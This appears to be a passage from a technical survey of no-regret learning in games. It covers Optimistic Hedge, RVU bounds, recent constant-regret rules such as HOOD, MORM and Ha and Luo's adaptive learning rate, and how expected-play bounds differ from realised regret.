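Halving the average regret takes 16 times as many games, compared with 4 times for a bound of order √T. Farina and Sandholm leave open whether a √T bound is possible here. But the guarantee holds against any opponents, so the argument for one-shot games applies directly. If n players each run the algorithm with failure probability δ/n, the empirical distribution of their plans approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, and in two-player zero-sum games the average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium. In experiments on two small games, Kuhn and Leduc poker, the algorithm came closer to equilibrium than earlier methods that also start without knowing the game.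 The best results came from a variant that mixes exploration into every decision but keeps the probability of each complete path the same as with a single coin toss.

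## Lower regret when every player runs a learning rule of the same kind

No learning rule can guarantee regret below order √T against an adversary, but losses are more predictable when learners play each other. If every player changes its mixed strategy only slightly between rounds, each player's losses also change only slightly, so the latest losses are a good forecast of the next.

The results that follow assume that each player observes the exact loss vector, whose entry ℓₜ(a) is now the expected loss of action a when the other players draw from their current mixed strategies. Regret means expected-play regret on these vectors. Nothing is random here, so the bounds hold with certainty.

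Plain Hedge cannot take full advantage of predictable losses. Xi Chen and Binghui Peng proved in 2020 that when every player runs Hedge, its regret can grow like √T, even with two players and two actions each.

### Counting the latest losses twice

Optimistic Hedge adds a forecast to the total losses Lₜ(a) before computing the weights. The forecast for round t + 1 is simply ℓₜ, so the next strategy pₜ₊₁(a) is proportional to

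exp(−η(Lₜ(a) + ℓₜ(a))).

Optimistic Hedge counts the latest loss vector twice, once as a past loss and once as a forecast of the next loss. Equivalently, it multiplies each action's probability by exp(−η(2ℓₜ(a) − ℓₜ₋₁(a))) and rescales. If an action's loss has just risen from 0.5 to 0.6, Hedge multiplies its weight by exp(−0.6η), while Optimistic Hedge multiplies it by exp(−0.7η), as if the rise would continue.

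*Optimization, Learning, and Games with Predictable Sequences* (2013) gives regret bounds for such updates that grow with the square root of the total squared forecast error, rather than the square root of T. To use these bounds in a game, we also need to know how large the forecast errors are, which depends on how much the other players change their strategies.

### Forecast error minus movement

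Let gₜ be the ordinary Hedge strategy after t rounds, proportional to exp(−ηLₜ(a)). Without a forecast, the learner would play gₜ₋₁ in round t, and with a perfect forecast it would play gₜ. Let Vₜ be the total weight Σₐ exp(−ηLₜ(a)). Applying the entropy identity for Hedge to the totals with and without the forecast gives

pₜ·ℓₜ = (1/η) ln(Vₜ₋₁/Vₜ) + (pₜ − gₜ)·(ℓₜ − ℓₜ₋₁) − (1/η)[KL(pₜ‖gₜ₋₁) + KL(gₜ‖pₜ)].

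Over T rounds, the first terms sum to at most L(a) + (ln K)/η for every action a, as in the proof for Hedge.

The second term comes from the forecast error. Let eₜ be the largest change in any action's loss since the previous round, and write ‖q‖₁ for the sum of the absolute values of q's entries. The strategies pₜ and gₜ differ only because of the forecast error, and a short calculation shows that

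KL(pₜ‖gₜ) + KL(gₜ‖pₜ) = η(pₜ − gₜ)·(ℓₜ − ℓₜ₋₁).

By Pinsker's inequality, KL(q‖p) ≥ ½‖q − p‖₁², so the left side is at least ‖pₜ − gₜ‖₁². The right side is at most η‖pₜ − gₜ‖₁eₜ. Therefore ‖pₜ − gₜ‖₁ ≤ ηeₜ, and the second term is at most ηeₜ².

The relative entropies in the last term limit the learner's movement from pₜ₋₁ to gₜ₋₁ and on to pₜ. Pinsker's inequality applied to both steps gives

regret ≤ (ln K)/η + η Σₜ eₜ² − (1/(4η)) Σₜ ‖pₜ − pₜ₋₁‖₁².

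*Fast Convergence of Regularized Learning in Games* (Syrgkanis, Luo and colleagues, 2015) introduced bounds of this form, called RVU bounds, for "regret bounded by variation in utilities". The learner's forecast errors raise the bound, and changes in its own strategy from round to round lower it.

### How the terms cancel across players

One player's movement is the source of the other players' forecast errors. With losses between 0 and 1, the change eₜ in player i's losses is at most the sum of ‖pₜ − pₜ₋₁‖₁ over the other n − 1 players. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, eₜ² is at most n − 1 times the sum of their squared movements. Each player's movement affects n − 1 others, so adding up all the regrets gives

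total regret ≤ (n ln K)/η + [η(n − 1)² − 1/(4η)] × (total squared movement),

plus at most η per player for the first round, in which there is no earlier loss vector to use as a forecast. With η = 1/(2(n − 1)), the bracket is zero and the total regret is at most 2n(n − 1) ln K + 1, however long the game lasts. For ten players with ten actions each, this is about 415. In smooth games, the welfare guarantee depends only on the sum of the regrets, so its error now shrinks like 1/T without any loss in the factor λ/(1 − μ).

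A bound on the sum of the players' regrets doesn't bound each player's regret, because regrets can be negative. One player could have a regret of 1,000 while another has −1,000.

This cannot happen in two-player zero-sum games, where the two regrets always add up to at least zero. *On Last-Iterate Convergence Beyond Zero-Sum Games* (2022) shows that the RVU bounds then limit the total squared movement. With η = 1/√8, adding the two players' bounds and using the nonnegative sum of regrets gives a total squared movement of at most 16 ln K + 2. This also limits each player's forecast errors, so each regret is at most 8.5 ln K + 1.1.

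For general games, Syrgkanis and colleagues used a simpler argument. A player's strategy moves by at most 2η per round, so each forecast error is at most 2η(n − 1), and the regret is at most (ln K)/η + 4η³(n − 1)²T. Setting η = (n − 1)^(−1/2) T^(−1/4) gives

regret ≤ (ln K + 4)√(n − 1) T^(1/4)

for every player. With two players, 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, this is 63, compared with 107 for Hedge.

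### Slow and fast oscillations

Chen and Peng lowered the exponent from 1/4 to 1/6 for two players. Daskalakis, Fishelson and Golowich (2021), in *Near-Optimal No-Regret Learning in General Games*, then removed the power of T altogether, for any number of players. Their version of the RVU bound involves only the player's own losses. Let F be the sum over rounds of the variance of ℓₜ(a) − ℓₜ₋₁(a) when a has distribution pₜ, and S the same sum for ℓₜ₋₁(a). For small η, the regret is at most about

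(ln K)/η + (η/2)(F − S).

Suppose the losses oscillate like a small sine wave that advances by an angle ω each round. Then F is about 2(1 − cos ω)S, and the last term becomes ηS(½ − cos ω). If the period is longer than six rounds, cos ω exceeds ½ and the oscillation lowers the regret. A faster oscillation raises it because the forecast is too far out of phase with the losses.

Players with a small η change their strategies smoothly, so fast oscillations in the losses should be weak. To prove this, Daskalakis and colleagues take differences of the loss sequence, then differences of those differences, and so on. Each step shrinks a wave only if its period is longer than six rounds, so if the high-order differences are tiny, the losses contain little fast oscillation. Using about log T steps and η of order 1/(n log⁴ T), they obtain regret of order n ln K log⁴ T for every player.

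Ha (2026), in *A Logarithmic Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, sharpened these estimates. The bound is

(ln K)/η + C + CηT exp(−c/(√n η)),

where c and C are constants. With η of order 1/(√n ln T), the last term stays bounded and the regret is of order √n ln K ln T.

### The first constant bounds

By then, two groups had independently found rules whose regret bounds don't grow with T. *Constant Individual Regret in General Games* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026), published at the end of August, gives a rule called ECHO-OFTRL, with regret of order n²¹ ln⁴ K. *Constant Regret in General Games via Higher-Order Optimism* (Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2026) followed within days. Its rule, HOOD, has regret of at most 45(n + 1)³(16 + 4 ln K + ln² K) for payoffs between −1 and 1.

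ECHO-OFTRL and HOOD both forecast from more than one past round. For example, the forecast 2ℓₜ − ℓₜ₋₁ extends the latest trend, and its error is the second difference of the losses rather than the first. In a game with n players, ECHO-OFTRL uses differences of order n and HOOD uses differences of order n + 1. Plain differences of order n can magnify a fast oscillation by a factor of 2ⁿ, so both rules discount older rounds. In ECHO-OFTRL, this reduces the factor to at most e ≈ 2.72. Abbadi and colleagues expand the forecast error into terms and show that each term they cannot yet control must involve a new player at the next order, so the expansion ends once all n players have appeared.

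Both rules also give each learner an extra variable between 0 and 1 that affects how strongly the learner responds to past losses. With this variable, the RVU argument bounds max(regret, 0), so one player's negative regret can no longer offset another's positive regret.

### How far plain Optimistic Hedge can go

Later in September, *A Horizon-Independent Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (Ha, 2026) proved that plain Optimistic Hedge also has constant regret. For every n and K, there are numbers η* and C* such that any η ≤ η* keeps regret at most (ln K)/η + C*η after every round. The proof gives no way to compute η* and C*, because it relies on a general theorem that certain infinite families of functions come from finitely many members.

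Dagan, Eisen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, found that the constant depends on whether there are two players or more than two. With two players, any η up to c/K, for some constant c, gives a regret of at most (ln K)/η + η. At η = c/K, this bound is of order K ln K.

The two-player proof approximates player 2's losses as constant over a short window. Player 1's losses then follow a ratio of sums of K exponentials, which cannot oscillate quickly compared with its size. Player 2's actual losses differ from the constant ones only if player 1 changes its strategy, which it does only when its own losses differ between actions. The approximation error is therefore small compared with S. This argument fails with three players because two of them can keep changing each other's strategies whatever the third does.

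Dagan and colleagues construct a game in which players 1 and 2 ignore player 3 but make its losses repeat every four rounds. Suppose player 3 has two options, and the first is better than the second by 1, 0, −1 and 0 in turn, so both have the same total loss over a full cycle. If player 3 runs Optimistic Hedge, it favours the first option in the round where that option is worse, and weights the two equally in the round where the first is better. It therefore loses about η/4 more per cycle than either option would, and its regret grows linearly.

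The difficult part is making slow learners oscillate so quickly, because a pair of players with a small η naturally cycles with a period of order 1/η or longer. Dagan and colleagues divide each player's actions into blocks of eight. The first block cycles slowly, and each later block responds to the square of the previous block's oscillation, which doubles the frequency. With 80 actions, the periods of the ten blocks fall from 2,048 rounds to 4.

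This construction does not work when the learning rate η is below about 2^(−K/8), but the term (ln K)/η is then exponentially large in K. Therefore, for every constant η up to some fixed limit and all sufficiently large K, regret reaches 2^(cK) in some three-player game, where c > 0 is a constant. For n players, the exponent is of order nK. The logarithmic bound still holds because its η depends on T, so each η has to work only up to round T.

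### MORM and the square root of n

Two rules avoid the exponential constant while still using only the previous round for their forecast. Soleymani and Piliouras (2026), in *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games*, call theirs MORM. It keeps the accumulated regrets of regret matching unchanged and multiplies each action's weight by a factor based on the action's relative payoff in the previous round. With η = 1/(32√n), every player's regret is at most

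96√n(2 + ln K).

The factor √n comes from measuring movement by changes in the square roots of the probabilities. Suppose the other players move from strategies pⱼ to qⱼ. Their joint distributions P and Q are products of these strategies, and

eₜ² ≤ Σ(√P − √Q)² ≤ Σⱼ Σₐ (√pⱼ(a) − √qⱼ(a))².

The earlier argument bounded eₜ² by n − 1 times a sum over the other players, but here the factor of n − 1 in that bound disappears. Summing over all players still contributes a factor of n − 1, so η can be of order 1/√n instead of 1/n.

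### Slowing down a player who does too well

*Cautiously Adaptive Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (Ha and Luo, 2026) reaches the same order, √n ln K, by changing only the learning rate of Optimistic Hedge. Ha and Luo found the learning-rate rule in discussions with ChatGPT 6 Pro, which also wrote the first proof of the main theorem.

Write βₜ for 1/ηₜ, so a larger β means slower learning. The rule has two fixed numbers, β = 128√n and Λ = 16(1 + ln K). It starts with β₁ = β, and after each round t the learner does the following:

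1. It computes its soft regret, R̂ₜ = (its total loss so far) + βₜ ln[(1/K) Σₐ exp(−Lₜ(a)/βₜ)].
2. It sets βₜ₊₁ = √(β² + (R̂ₜ/Λ)²).
3. It plays each action with probability proportional to exp(−(Lₜ(a) + ℓₜ(a))/βₜ₊₁).

Soft regret compares the learner with the best mixed strategy when concentrated strategies carry an entropy penalty. It is at most ordinary regret and at least ordinary regret minus βₜ ln K.

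With two players and two actions, β is 181 and Λ is 27, so the learning rate starts at 0.0055. If a player does so well that its soft regret reaches −10,000, β rises to 411 and the learning rate falls to 0.0024. The player then changes its strategy less from round to round, which makes everyone else's losses easier to predict. Soleymani, Piliouras and Farina introduced this principle in 2025 and called it cautious optimism, but their rule must solve a small optimisation problem in every round.

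The step-size rule also restores the cancellation argument. Since βₜ₊₁ is at least |R̂ₜ|/Λ, each player's normalised regret R̂ₜ/βₜ₊₁ lies between −Λ and Λ. The lower bound takes the place of the nonnegative sum of regrets in zero-sum games.

Let A be the total relative entropy between a player's strategies and those it would have played with perfect forecasts, and let M be a similar total for the difference that the forecasts made, with each round divided by βₜ². Ha and Luo prove that every player satisfies

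R̂/β_{T+1} ≤ (3/2)A − ½β²M,

where R̂ is its final soft regret. The left side exceeds −Λ, so β²M is at most 2Λ + 3A. In self-play, the largest A among the players is at most 6/β² + 1,024n times the largest M. Since β² = 16,384n, the largest A is at most

6/β² + (2Λ + 3A)/16.

Solving for A gives A ≤ Λ/4. The normalised soft regret is then at most 3Λ/8, and converting back to ordinary regret gives at most (7/8)βΛ. Ha and Luo round this up to 5120√n ln K.

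Ordinary regret would not work in step 2. The learner gives every action some probability, even one whose loss is always high, and the losses from playing that action add to ordinary regret. The learner would then slow down, which would keep the bad action's probability from falling. Ha and Luo construct a two-player game with four actions in which this loop makes regret grow linearly. Soft regret avoids this slowdown because its comparison strategy also gives bad actions some probability.

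### When the constants beat Hedge

A constant bound eventually falls below Hedge's bound of √(T ln K / 2), but the constants are large. For 5120√n ln K, the crossing comes at

T = 2 × 5120² × n ln K,

which is about 73 million rounds for two players with two actions. By then, Hedge's bound is already below 0.0001 per round. The table gives the bounds for losses between 0 and 1, which halves the constant for HOOD.

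| Rule | Bound, 2 players and 2 actions | Rounds to beat Hedge | Bound, 10 players and 10 actions | Rounds to beat Hedge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HOOD | 11,700 | 395 million | 914,000 | 725 billion |
| Ha and Luo's rule, as stated | 5,019 | 73 million | 37,300 | 1.2 billion |
| Ha and Luo's rule, from the proof | 4,291 | 53 million | 18,700 | 304 million |
| MORM | 366 | 390,000 | 1,306 | 1.5 million |

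These are worst-case guarantees, and actual regret may be much lower. In Ha and Luo's experiments, the regret of Optimistic Hedge with a constant η levelled off at values that grew exponentially with the number of players and actions, while the regret of their own rule stayed far lower.

When a computer knows the game and simulates every player, constant regret makes the average of the joint mixed strategies approach a coarse correlated equilibrium at rate 1/T. With ten players and ten actions, MORM's bound guarantees an ε-approximate equilibrium in fewer rounds than Hedge's bound only when ε is below about 0.0009.

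### What happens when players draw actions

The two-bin game of Foster and colleagues shows why these bounds do not apply to actual play. Each player's loss is 1 if both choose the same bin and 0 otherwise. If both players start by choosing uniformly at random, each bin has an expected loss of ½, so the loss vectors and strategies never change. Every rule above has zero regret on these expected losses.

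The actual choices are fair coin tosses. Over T rounds, the opponent will by chance use one bin less often than the other, and always choosing that bin would have given a total loss below T/2. Realised regret therefore averages about 0.4√T, which is about 40 after 10,000 rounds and 3,400 after 73 million.

In general, the gap between realised and expected-play regret now includes the luck of the other players' draws, which differs from one comparison action to another. A union bound over the K actions is therefore necessary after all. If a rule's expected-play regret is at most C, then with probability at least 1 − δ

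realised regret ≤ C + √(2T ln(K/δ)).

The second term alone is larger than the whole bound for Hedge learning from the actual losses of all actions. With two actions, 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.01, the second term is 326 and the Hedge bound is 211. The constant bounds therefore do not improve the guarantee for realised regret.

Optimistic rules could also learn from the actual losses, but their forecasts would then be noisy. In the two-bin game, the loss vector flips between (1, 0) and (0, 1) in about half of all rounds, however slowly the players learn. The sum of the eₜ² is then about T/2, and the best η gives regret of order √T again. Exact expected losses are hard to compute, because with ten players and ten actions each, computing one action's expected loss directly means averaging over a billion combinations of the others' actions.

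### If an opponent departs from the rule

A constant learning rate is risky when the other players may not run the same kind of rule. If an opponent makes the losses of two actions alternate between (0, 1) and (1, 0), as in the sequence on which following the leader does badly, Optimistic Hedge loses about 3η/8 more per round than either action. This is three times Hedge's excess loss, because Optimistic Hedge's forecast is wrong every round.

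Syrgkanis and colleagues use a doubling trick to protect the learner when other players depart from the rule. The learner sets a limit on the total squared change in its losses. When the total exceeds that limit, the learner restarts with a higher limit and a lower learning rate. This keeps regret at order √T, up to logarithmic factors, against any opponent, and preserves the fast rates in self-play. Constant regret bounds allow a simpler test: if a player's regret exceeds the bound for self-play, someone must have departed from the rule, and the player can switch to an ordinary no-regret rule. Abbadi and colleagues propose a switch of this kind for HOOD.

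MORM has a version that lowers its learning rate when the observed losses require it. In self-play this never happens, and against any opponent it guarantees

regret ≤ 96√n(2 + ln K) + 21√(T(2 + ln K)).

Ha and Luo's rule needs no separate safeguard because its learning rate falls as soft regret grows. Its regret against any opponent is at most 9√(T ln K), about 13 times Hedge's bound, once T reaches 16,384n ln K. For two players with two actions each, that threshold is about 23,000 rounds.

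### Games with states

Similar methods speed up learning in Markov games. *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (Yorulmaz and Basar, 2025) uses a cautious version of Optimistic Hedge in every state and at every step, and updates the value estimates as the strategies change. The possible gain from deviating shrinks like (ln K)² ln T / T, compared with (ln T)⁵/T for the best earlier method.

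V-learning has the slower rate of 1/√T, but it learns from sampled rewards and states. Yorulmaz and Basar assume that each player has an oracle that gives the expected reward and next-state probabilities of every action under the others' current strategies. Their faster rate therefore measures how quickly strategies settle without sampling noise.
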